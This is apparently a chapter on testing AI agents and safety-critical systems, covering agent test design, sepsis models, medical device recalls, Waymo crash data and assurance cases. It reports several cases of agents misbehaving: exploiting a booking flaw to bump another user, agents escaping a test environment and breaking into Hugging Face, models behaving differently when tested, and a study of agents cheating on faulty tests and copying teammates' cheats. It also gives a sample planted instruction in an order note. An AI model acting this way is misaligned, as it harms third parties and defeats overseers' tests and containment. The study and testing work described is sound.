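An agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to book a gym class in Australia. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A test that checked only whether the user got a place could have passed that agent.

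In October 2026 IMDA released a second starter kit, for agents. It has four steps, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026): identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and logs, then monitor the agent and test it again. The tester examines the whole course of a task, including the tools the agent used, the information it read, the decisions it made, any unauthorised actions, and whether it kept to its permissions. More than 20 companies that deploy or test agents took part in the consultation.

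Suppose a shop wants an agent that can read orders, email customers and refund up to $100. A tester could build a copy of the shop's system with invented customers and try the following:

- **An ordinary request:** a customer is owed $60. Afterwards there should be one refund of $60 to that customer and no other change in the database.
- **Access:** the log should show that the agent opened only that customer's order.
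- **A limit:** a customer asks for $150. The agent should pass the request to a member of staff instead of making two refunds of $75.
- **A fault:** the payment system makes the refund but sends no confirmation. The agent should check before trying again, or the customer may receive the money twice.
- **A hostile instruction:** a note in the order asks for other customers' addresses. The agent should ignore it.

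A script can score most of these cases by checking the database and the log against a written rule, so agents are in one way easier to evaluate than chatbots. Scoring the emails may still require a judge.

Testers should check separately whether the agent attempts refunds above the limit and whether the payment system blocks them. An agent that often attempts $150 refunds does no damage as long as the payment system blocks them, but the shop is then relying on a single safeguard. IMDA's kit covers both the agent's compliance with its permissions and the safeguards themselves.

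The test environment needs safeguards too. Chee reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to complete a task. Before a test, testers should confirm that the agent cannot reach real customers, payments or outside networks. Some models can also tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not continue after deployment.

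### Repeated trials

A client usually needs an agent to work every time. If it succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, the probability of eight successes in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%.

An office that gives the agent eight such jobs a day would see at least one failure on most days.

Some suppliers report whether an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts. An agent that succeeds half the time has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, but only a 0.4% chance of succeeding in all eight. The first figure may be relevant to a programmer who can run all the attempts and keep the one that works, but the second is much closer to what a client needs to know about an agent that sends payments.

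The calculation depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. An agent might always complete nine kinds of task and always fail at a tenth kind, which still gives an average of 90%, but on any one of the nine it will succeed eight times out of eight. The client could deploy it for those nine and give the tenth to a person. To tell this agent from one that fails at random, the tester has to run each task several times, as Kelly and colleagues did with their questions.

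The tester must restore the environment before every run, because if the agent has already made a refund, its next attempt at the same job is a different test. The test report should also separate failures by their consequences, since an agent that stops and asks for help in 10% of runs is much safer than one that pays the wrong person as often.

### Agents that see each other's work

Repeated trials of one agent may still not predict how it behaves in a team. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading commercial models. The agents had to solve programming problems that included one faulty test. They could pass that test only by tailoring their code to it, which the instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

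Agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a record showing their teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Agents also cheated without an example. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of the team agents cheated. Their instructions included a sentence telling them that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, and Vaid traced the cheating to that sentence. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Only four of 68 team agents cheated when the record was empty and the sentence was absent. A tester who leaves out one line of the real instructions may therefore measure the wrong behaviour.

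Rejecting the cheats did not reliably stop agents from copying them. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it, probably in part because the record showed them a method that worked. When a cheat had been accepted, adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Both findings suggest that operators should remove cheats from the shared record as well as reject them, although Vaid did not test this directly.

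Warnings from honest agents were more effective. In one experiment, a message that named the faulty test and repeated the rule cut cheating from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. But when the record already showed that the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

The effect varied greatly between models. With one accepted cheat in the record, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. These results don't settle which company's models are safer in teams, because in another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

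Agents did not always keep cheating. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second. Starting a new conversation for each task may limit the spread.

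All the tasks were programming problems in which honest code could not pass, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The 94% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents cheat in real work, but it does show that an agent that rarely cheats alone can cheat far more often in a team. A client planning to deploy a team should have the testers run the whole team under its real instructions, plant an accepted cheat in the shared record, and count how many agents copy it.

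## What systems in use reveal about the tests

A test before deployment predicts how a system will perform afterwards, and records of real use can show whether the prediction was right. Two of the fullest public records come from American hospitals and driverless taxis.

### Between testing and full use

In silent running, also called shadow mode, a system processes live data while the existing process makes every decision. A hospital could score each new patient with a new model, hide the scores from its staff and later compare them with what happened. The inputs are real, including their gaps and delays, and the model's mistakes harm nobody. The hidden scores also cannot influence the diagnoses that the hospital will use to judge the model. But the hospital does not learn how staff would respond to the scores. Silent running is also less informative for a car. If the software would have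 turned left and the driver went straight on, the recording does not show what would have happened after the turn.

A limited release lets the system act, but only for a few users or in a small area. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that Waymo's taxis drove 74,000 miles without a human driver in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Human drivers there have about 4.6 police-reported crashes per million miles, so taxis no safer than human drivers would have had about a 70% chance of driving the first 74,000 miles without a police-reported crash. The first stage of a release can therefore reveal common faults but not rare ones. Before each stage, the company should decide which results would stop the expansion.

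In the third approach, a person stays in charge and can overrule the system. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) describes how trained operators sat behind the wheel of test cars and took over when a failure seemed imminent. Engineers then worked out what the car would have done without the intervention. That step usually needs a simulator, so the simulator's errors affect the result. The person may also fail to intervene, as the Uber safety driver did in Tempe.

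### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of developing it. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, was 0.63. This was substantially worse than Epic had reported. Random scoring would give 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside studies.

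Part of the gap came from the labels, because Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but considered billing codes too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the score can look accurate while giving the doctor little new information. This resembles the leakage in the blood-pressure example.

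Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the original's simple regression with a large set of decision trees, addressed both of these problems, and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. Epic reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues then measured the new version's performance in live use over 227,091 hospital visits (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). To compare sites, they set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score.

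| Health system | AUC | Alert threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 10% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20% |

Epic's AUC figures were a good prediction this time, and the new version beat the old one at every site. But a hospital could not have used the AUC figures to plan its nurses' work. Between 74% and 87% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower share of correct flags than Oregon, because sepsis was less common among its patients. The right threshold also varied so much between sites that Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases using Emory's threshold.

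The researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour without an available blood count, because the model's scores are unreliable in those cases. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of the total.

Some of the variation was predictable. The new version did worse at the two sites that were single specialist centres, where patients are more complicated and sepsis tends to start later. Researchers had already found that the first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Before buying, a hospital can compare its patients with those in a published study, but Wong and colleagues still recommend local validation.

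A live model's accuracy is hard to measure because its alerts change what doctors do. Suppose 100 patients would develop sepsis without treatment, the model flags 60 of them, and prompt treatment prevents it in 20. The records now show 80 cases, of which the model flagged 40. Its sensitivity appears to have fallen from 60% to 50% because the cases it helped prevent are not counted. Alerts can also make the model look more accurate than it is. The study's definition of sepsis requires antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both makes the patient more likely to meet the definition.

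Wong and colleagues found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model went live, which makes a large bias less likely. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. They did not examine whether the model saved lives. In August 2025 more than 100 health organisations were still using the original version.

### What recalls can and cannot show

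If weak testing lets faulty products onto the market, devices with less evidence behind them should have more recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined this using records from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Of 950 AI devices the FDA had cleared, 60 (6.3%) had been recalled. These devices had 182 recalls in total, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate earlier research had reported for all devices cleared by the same route.

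In one study, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation as for devices with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found a weaker link. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which had been recalled, typically after about 15 months. Companies had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But devices without a study may differ in other ways, such as whether they combine software with hardware. Products that do had a recall rate of 12.1%, compared with 2.1% for software alone.

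After adjusting for such differences and for how long each device had been on the market, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device had a 4.9% chance of a recall within a year without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely. Where the records did not show whether there had been a study, the risk was 1.39 times as high as with a study, with an uncertainty range of 0.84 to 3.52. The evidence suggests that missing validation is associated with more recalls, but it doesn't show that requiring a study would prevent them.

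Recalls are also a poor measure of how well the devices work. A company can only recall a device for a fault that somebody has noticed, so a popular product may have more recalls than an equally faulty one with few users. That could be one reason publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest another reason, pressure from investors to launch quickly. They included recalls for physical and biochemical hazards, which may have nothing to do with a model's accuracy, and left out software updates that companies had not labelled as recalls. They also counted a single fault once for every device it affected. A model that misses more patients than its supplier claimed may never be recalled.

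The most common problem with the recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study was how people used them, which a test on stored images would not reveal. Trials that compare care with and without the device could reveal such problems and show whether patients benefit, but they are rare. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* reports that about half of AI devices had a published clinical study when the FDA authorised them, and that only 2% of those studies were randomised trials. Another article gives the number of devices tested on patient outcomes in its title, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

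### Driverless miles

The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Using the formula for failure-free cases, Kalra and Paddock calculated that a driverless fleet would need to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take about 8.8 billion miles.

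Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before release. At the time, Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, reports 271.3 million miles without a driver up to June 2026. That is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but it is not proof of safety, because the calculation assumes no deaths and a single unchanged system. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, and acknowledges that it has too few miles for a statistically significant one.

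Less severe crashes are common enough to compare. The counts below follow from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

| Type of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

Three crashes is a small number, but even allowing for chance, the reduction in the first row is at least about 85%. The bigger uncertainty is whether 58 is the right number to compare those three crashes with.

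Waymo takes its human crash rates from the counties where its cars drive, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where it drives most. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because nobody publishes human mileage by hour. None of its cities has much snow.

Human drivers also report fewer of their crashes than Waymo does. American regulators estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes those two comparisons less favourable to its cars.

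Comparisons of crash rates can also mislead when the units differ. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but involves two crashed vehicles. The national figure of 1.9 per million miles, cited earlier, counts crashes, while the figure for crashed vehicles is 3.3. A company that counts every crash involving one of its cars should compare its rate with the second figure, or its cars will look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

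*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's own staff, describes the method behind the figures on Waymo's website. As an outside check, Teoh and colleagues read the reports that companies must send to the US road safety regulator and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06.

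The reduction was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but there were only two crashes. Waymo drove most of its miles in Phoenix, but the mix of cities had a negligible effect on the total. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there gives a reduction of about 67%.

The choice of human benchmark matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. Waymo adds unreported crashes and concentrates on the streets its cars use, whereas Teoh and colleagues use the police-reported rate for the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have a lower injury crash rate than human drivers in both comparisons, by about 90% with Waymo's benchmark and 76% with Teoh and colleagues', although the two comparisons cover different years.

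Some of the difference in injuries arises because driverless cars often have nobody inside to be hurt, as was true of the Waymo car in 31 of the 64 crashes. Empty cars don't explain the reduction in crashes of all kinds. Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo for the mileage because no national rule requires companies to report it. Other operators publish little or none, so the results don't cover their cars. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and calls for better federal monitoring.

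The evidence on deaths is still the weakest. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes involving driverless cars in the period they studied. Human drivers on the same kinds of road were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so over 50 million miles a fleet no safer than human drivers would average about one and have about a one in three chance of none. Over 271 million miles, such a fleet would average about six, and the difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers would be statistically clear only if Waymo's cars had been involved in no more than one.

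The record supports the claim that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places where they operate, but it does not show how well Waymo's tests predicted this. To find out, a client or regulator could ask a developer for the crash rate it predicted before each release and compare it with the rate that followed.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems must be much more reliable than a car. A common target for the most dangerous failures in airliners is fewer than one in a billion flight hours. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, at NASA, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in Britain, argued in separate papers that software testing could not demonstrate such a low rate.

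Showing it with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure. One copy of the system would need 342,000 years, and a thousand copies would need 342. Littlewood and Strigini put the problem another way. If a tester begins with no idea of the failure rate, and the system runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will survive another s hours is

t / (t + s).

After a program has run for 10,000 hours without failure, it has a 50% chance of surviving another 10,000, but only about a 0.001% chance of surviving a billion. Tests therefore cannot establish that a given program is that reliable, though such programs may be possible.

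One reply is redundancy. Suppose an aircraft has two separate systems, each of which fails once in 10,000 hours, a rate testers can check in about 30,000 hours. If the failures were independent, both systems would fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of the first system's failures come from conditions that also make the second fail, the pair fails once in a million hours, 100 times as often. Butler and Finelli objected that testers can't assume independence, and that demonstrating it would take as much testing as the original problem. The objection is at least as strong for learned components, because two networks trained on the same images may miss the same pedestrian.

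Another reply is that testers rarely start from ignorance. They may have mathematical proofs, simulations and years of experience with an earlier version. Bayesian methods combine such prior evidence with test results, but ordinary versions require testers to specify how likely every possible failure rate is, which nobody can justify. Littlewood, Strigini and others later developed conservative Bayesian inference, which requires them to specify much less.

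The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some very good value ε. The method then assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with that statement. If the system is good, its rate is exactly ε, and if it is not, its rate is only just above the acceptable limit b, where it is hardest to detect. After n miles without a failure, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

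θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

Under Kalra and Paddock's limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a car needs about 275 million miles without a death to reach 95% confidence. If earlier evidence gives 90% confidence that the car is ten times better than the limit, it needs about 76 million. If that prior confidence is only 50%, it needs about 300 million. The reduction in mileage depends on the strength of the earlier evidence, so overstating it is dangerous. If the assessor claims 90% when the evidence justifies only 50%, driving 76 million miles without a death gives 68% confidence instead of 95%.

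For the airliner, the same 90% prior still leaves about 830 million hours of testing. Almost all the confidence therefore has to come from the design and from simpler parts that engineers can analyse. This is a strong reason not to use a learned component anywhere its failure alone could bring down the aircraft. Cars are easier to test because the fatality rate for human drivers is about one death in 3.7 million hours, at an average of 25 mph. Developers can eventually measure a rate like that with a large fleet, but only by carrying the public during the test.

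### Monitoring for change

Distribution shift is the drift of real data away from the test data. The inputs can change, as when a hospital starts to treat older patients, and so can the link between inputs and outcomes, as when a laboratory changes how it measures a chemical.

Outcomes are the most direct thing to monitor. If a sepsis model normally catches 60% of cases, a hospital needs about 190 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. Michigan, with around 11 cases a day, could collect that many in two and a half weeks. A small hospital with one case a day would need more than six months. A lender monitoring a loan model may wait years to learn who defaults.

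Inputs are available immediately, so many monitoring tools compare recent inputs with the training data. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts the inputs into groups and adds up

(a − e) × ln(a/e)

for each group, where e is its expected share and a its actual share. If patients over 80 rise from 10% to 20% of the total, the index is about 0.08. Many users treat anything below 0.1 as stable, so this monitor would stay quiet although the number of very old patients had doubled. A lower limit would catch the change but would also raise more alarms about harmless ones. And no measure of the inputs can detect a change in what they mean.

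A run-time monitor can instead try to recognise each unfamiliar input and pass it to a person. This is difficult because a model's confidence is unreliable. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs must divide its probability between the two, and may assign a 99% probability to "dog" when shown a fox. Estimating how common an input is can also fail. In 2019 Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that a model trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 gave a higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to photographs like those in its training set.

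False alarms add to the difficulty, as they do in screening for a rare disease. If one input in 1,000 is truly unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary inputs will raise more than 50 false alarms for every real one, and the staff who check them will soon stop looking carefully. Developers can also test the detector only on unfamiliar inputs they have thought of, which may leave out the ones that matter most. It helps if experts also review a small random sample of ordinary cases, since this can reveal errors that the detector missed.

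### What survives an update

A changed system needs new evidence, but the old evidence may still have some value. If the model handles each input separately, a tester can use the old evidence by running both versions on the same recorded inputs and comparing their outputs. If the old version had an error rate below 0.1%, and the new one gives a different output in 0.5% of cases, the new error rate cannot be above 0.6%, even if every changed output is wrong. Out of 100,000 recorded inputs, the tester would have to check only the 500 whose outputs changed to find out how many of those outputs are wrong. The other 99,500 need no labels, but the recorded inputs still have to resemble future ones.

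Testers should also run this check after a change to the prompt, alert threshold, camera or document collection. A company that rents a language model may not control when the supplier changes it, so it should regularly run a fixed set of questions to detect changes. Local adjustment also changes a model. Every hospital in the study by Wong and colleagues had adjusted Epic's model to its own patients, so the researchers could not say how the unadjusted version would perform. The 95 organisations that had installed the model by August 2025 may be running many different versions of it.

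The same shortcut fails for a car or an agent because, as with silent running, a recording cannot show what would have happened if the system had acted differently. The developer has to rerun the simulations and repeat the staged release, at least on a small scale. The developer also has to do this when cars move into a new city or onto freeways, even if the software is unchanged, because the earlier miles did not cover those conditions.

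Waymo evaluates each new software release separately before deployment, but it pools miles across releases when analysing crashes, since dividing them would leave too few crashes in each group. The pooled record is useful as prior evidence about the next version if the changes are modest, but years of good results could mask a recent deterioration. Waymo could partly check for this by tracking crashes with serious injuries. Human drivers in its areas have 0.21 of these per million miles, so if a new release covered about 14 million miles without one, Waymo could conclude with 95% confidence that the release's rate was lower. That would take a few weeks at Waymo's current rate of millions of miles a week. The same check for deaths would take far longer, and the next update would probably arrive first.

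## Combining the evidence, and what regulators accept

A client about to deploy a system may have a test score, a robustness report, some simulated runs and a few thousand miles of road data. None of these results shows by itself that the system is safe enough to use. An assurance case sets out the reasoning that leads from the results to that conclusion, so that others can check it. Britain formally introduced such cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

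### Claim, context, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector is at least 93% accurate". Evidence is something that establishes a fact, such as a test report. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Most cases also give a context, the conditions in which the claim is meant to hold, such as daylight in UK towns.

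The argument that connects the evidence to the claim is the easiest part to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for the most capable general-purpose models, which uses evidence alone to support the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A reader can see which tests the developers ran, but not why those tests would rule out an attack that nobody has thought of.

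Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, separate what a test measured from what the result means. Anyone with the records can check that a detector was right on 950 of 1,000 test images. But the client needs to know that it will be right at least 93% of the time on UK streets. The test result supports that claim only if the images resemble those streets, and conditions like this are often the main source of doubt.

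### A short case for the pedestrian detector

Suppose the main claim is that the detector's errors do not create an unacceptable risk to pedestrians when the car drives itself in UK towns in daylight. The results below are invented, but the requirements come from the crossing example.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Step left unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are strict enough | Hazard analysis and braking calculation | Missing a pedestrian in one frame out of five is safe, and people cross only at crossings |
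| The detector meets the accuracy requirement on UK streets | 950 of 1,000 held-out images correct | The images represent UK streets |
| It still does so in fog or with a scratched lens | Scores on artificially altered images | Artificial fog affects the detector in the same way as real fog |
| The car stops in time | 1,000 simulated crossings without a collision | The simulator reproduces the camera's errors and people's behaviour |
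| The results hold on real roads | 10,000 miles with a safety driver and no collision | The car will also avoid failures too rare to appear in 10,000 miles |

Some of the evidence helps fill gaps elsewhere in the table. The simulation tests whether occasional missed frames stop the car from braking in time, and the road miles partly check the simulator. But the road miles are weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, they show with 95% confidence only that the car has fewer than about 300 collisions per million miles, while the average American driver has about 1.9 crashes per million miles.

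To fill the gap in the first row, the developers need a separate claim, with its own evidence, about people who cross elsewhere. More testing at crossings would not fill it.

### Recording the reasons for doubt

A defeater is a specific reason why part of a case might be wrong. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types, which in the pedestrian example could be:

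- **Rebutting:** the claim is false, because the detector misses people in wheelchairs.
- **Undermining:** the evidence is unreliable, because the same street appears in both the training and test images.
- **Undercutting:** the evidence is sound but the conclusion does not follow, because the production car's camera sits lower than the one used in the test.

For each defeater, the team then has to answer it with new evidence, change the system, narrow the claim or openly accept the remaining risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) suggests choosing which defeaters to investigate first by how much each would damage the main claim, how likely it is to be right and how much work it would take to resolve.

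The best evidence that this helps comes from *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, for which Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people with experience of real cases. All 19 had used review by colleagues or independent reviewers, 12 had used defeaters and nine had used checklists. One participant's organisation had produced a safety case for each release of its product. When it first looked for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had missed, and about 12 of them were not easy to fix.

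The interviewees also said that nobody knows when to stop looking for defeaters, and that some people worry that leaving resolved ones in the document will invite criticism from readers who don't know the method. Some researchers measure confidence by the share of raised defeaters that have been resolved, but that share is easy to inflate. A team could report that it had resolved nine out of ten even if the tenth was that nobody had tested the detector on wheelchair users.

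Records of defeaters are often poor. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and sets out 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including who raised it, which part of the system it affects, what risk remains and what should cause the team to reconsider it. The last of these is particularly useful for learned components, because retraining can reopen a doubt the team had settled. Gohar and colleagues have tried their format on two examples but have not yet tested it with users.

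### Putting a number on confidence

Some assessors assign a probability to each claim and calculate their confidence in the whole case. Barrett and colleagues tried this on part of a case that an AI model would not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. It had seven components, all of which had to hold. If the components are independent, the overall confidence is the product of the seven values, so 95% confidence in the whole requires

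0.95^(1/7) ≈ 99.3%

confidence in each component. With 95% confidence in each, the total would be only about 70%. Barrett and colleagues expect 99.3% to be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future.

But multiplying the confidences is misleading if the same doubt applies to all the components. Suppose the assessor is only 95% sure of each one because the test data may not represent real use. Either all seven components would then hold or none would, so the overall confidence would be 95%. Multiplying would give a lower figure because it counts the same doubt seven times.

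A more dangerous mistake can happen when several pieces of evidence support the same claim. Assessors can then multiply the doubts instead of the confidences, but this is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. In an example from Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an analysis of the code without running it gives 90%. If the two are independent, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so the confidence is 99.5%.

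The same calculation could be badly wrong for the pedestrian detector. Suppose the held-out test, the altered-image test and the simulation each leave 10% doubt. Multiplying the three gives 0.1%. But if the developers based all three on recordings from the same few streets, there may be a 5% chance that those streets are too unrepresentative for any of the results to be trusted. If that 5% makes up half of each 10%, the combined doubt is still about 5%, or 50 times the product.

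Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, worked out how much a second argument can add. Let α be the doubt that each argument leaves when its assumptions are true, and r the probability that both arguments rest on false assumptions. On cautious assumptions, the total doubt is at most

α(1 − r) + r.

In their example, α is 10% and each argument's assumptions have a 10% chance of being false, so one argument gives 81% confidence. With two arguments, the confidence depends on r, the chance that both sets of assumptions are false. If the two sets fail independently, r is 1% and the confidence rises to 89.1%. If r is 5%, the confidence is 85.5%. If they always fail together, r is 10% and the second argument adds no confidence.

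These figures are based on the assumption that two sound arguments are no more convincing than one. If together they made the claim certain, the figure for the independent case would be 97.2%. The answer therefore depends heavily on quantities the assessor can only estimate.

Uncertainty about whether the methods are independent also affects the combined confidence. In the example of unreachable code, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the 99.5% by 90% confidence that the two methods are sufficiently different, which gives 89.5%. This is less than the 95% from testing alone, because the formula assumes zero confidence if the methods overlap. If testing would still justify 95% confidence in that case, the combined figure would be about 99%. Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend multiplying confidences for general use, and suggest trying several assumptions about the overlap to see how much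 the result changes.

A single probability also hides the difference between missing evidence and conflicting evidence. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, use three numbers instead. With r pieces of evidence for a claim and s against it,

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

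With no evidence, uncertainty is 100%. With 49 pieces of evidence for a claim and 49 against it, belief and disbelief are both 49% and uncertainty is 2%. A single probability could be 50% in both situations, although the assessor needs more testing in the first and an explanation of why the tests disagree in the second. The method has different rules for combining independent and dependent evidence, but the assessor must decide which applies.

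There is little evidence that any of these calculations gives trustworthy results in practice. Graydon and Holloway, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, point out that inventors of such methods usually offer one plausible example instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study. Diemert and colleagues report that Graydon and Holloway had little success reproducing published examples and found some of the results implausible. Bloomfield and Rushby say their new method avoids these problems. The numbers are probably most useful for showing which doubt matters most, and "95% confidence" does not mean a measured 5% chance of an accident.

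### Safety cases for newer AI systems

Traditional safety cases depend on engineers knowing what a system is designed to do and being able to keep the approved version fixed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues explain why these conditions are hard to meet for language models and agents. Developers discover many of a model's abilities after training it, and an outside supplier may update the model without the deployer's control. Often there is also no agreed right answer, so the safety case may have to rest on the claim that the system is no worse than the existing process. They apply their approach to a government system that evaluates tenders. Comparing such a system with human officials is informative only if somebody has measured how often the officials make mistakes.

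Feakins and colleagues argue that much recent work on safety cases for the most capable models relies too heavily on tests of the finished model. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft's safety depends on engineering decisions made throughout its development as well as on tests. The criticism is fair where developers could have reduced a risk earlier, for example by removing dangerous material from the training data. But if some abilities appear only after training, a model's safety case has to rely more on tests of the finished product than an aircraft's does.

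The case for a driving system that combines vision and language needs claims about how it responds to instructions as well as how it drives. Yu and colleagues' case for SimLingo includes one goal that the system rejects dangerous instructions and another that it accepts safe ones. Both are necessary, because a car that refused every instruction would meet the first goal but be useless. Testers also have to combine instructions with traffic situations, because "reverse" may be safe on an empty road but not when a child is behind the car. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions for later work, but a case for a real car would have to cover both.

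### Paper safety and confirmation bias

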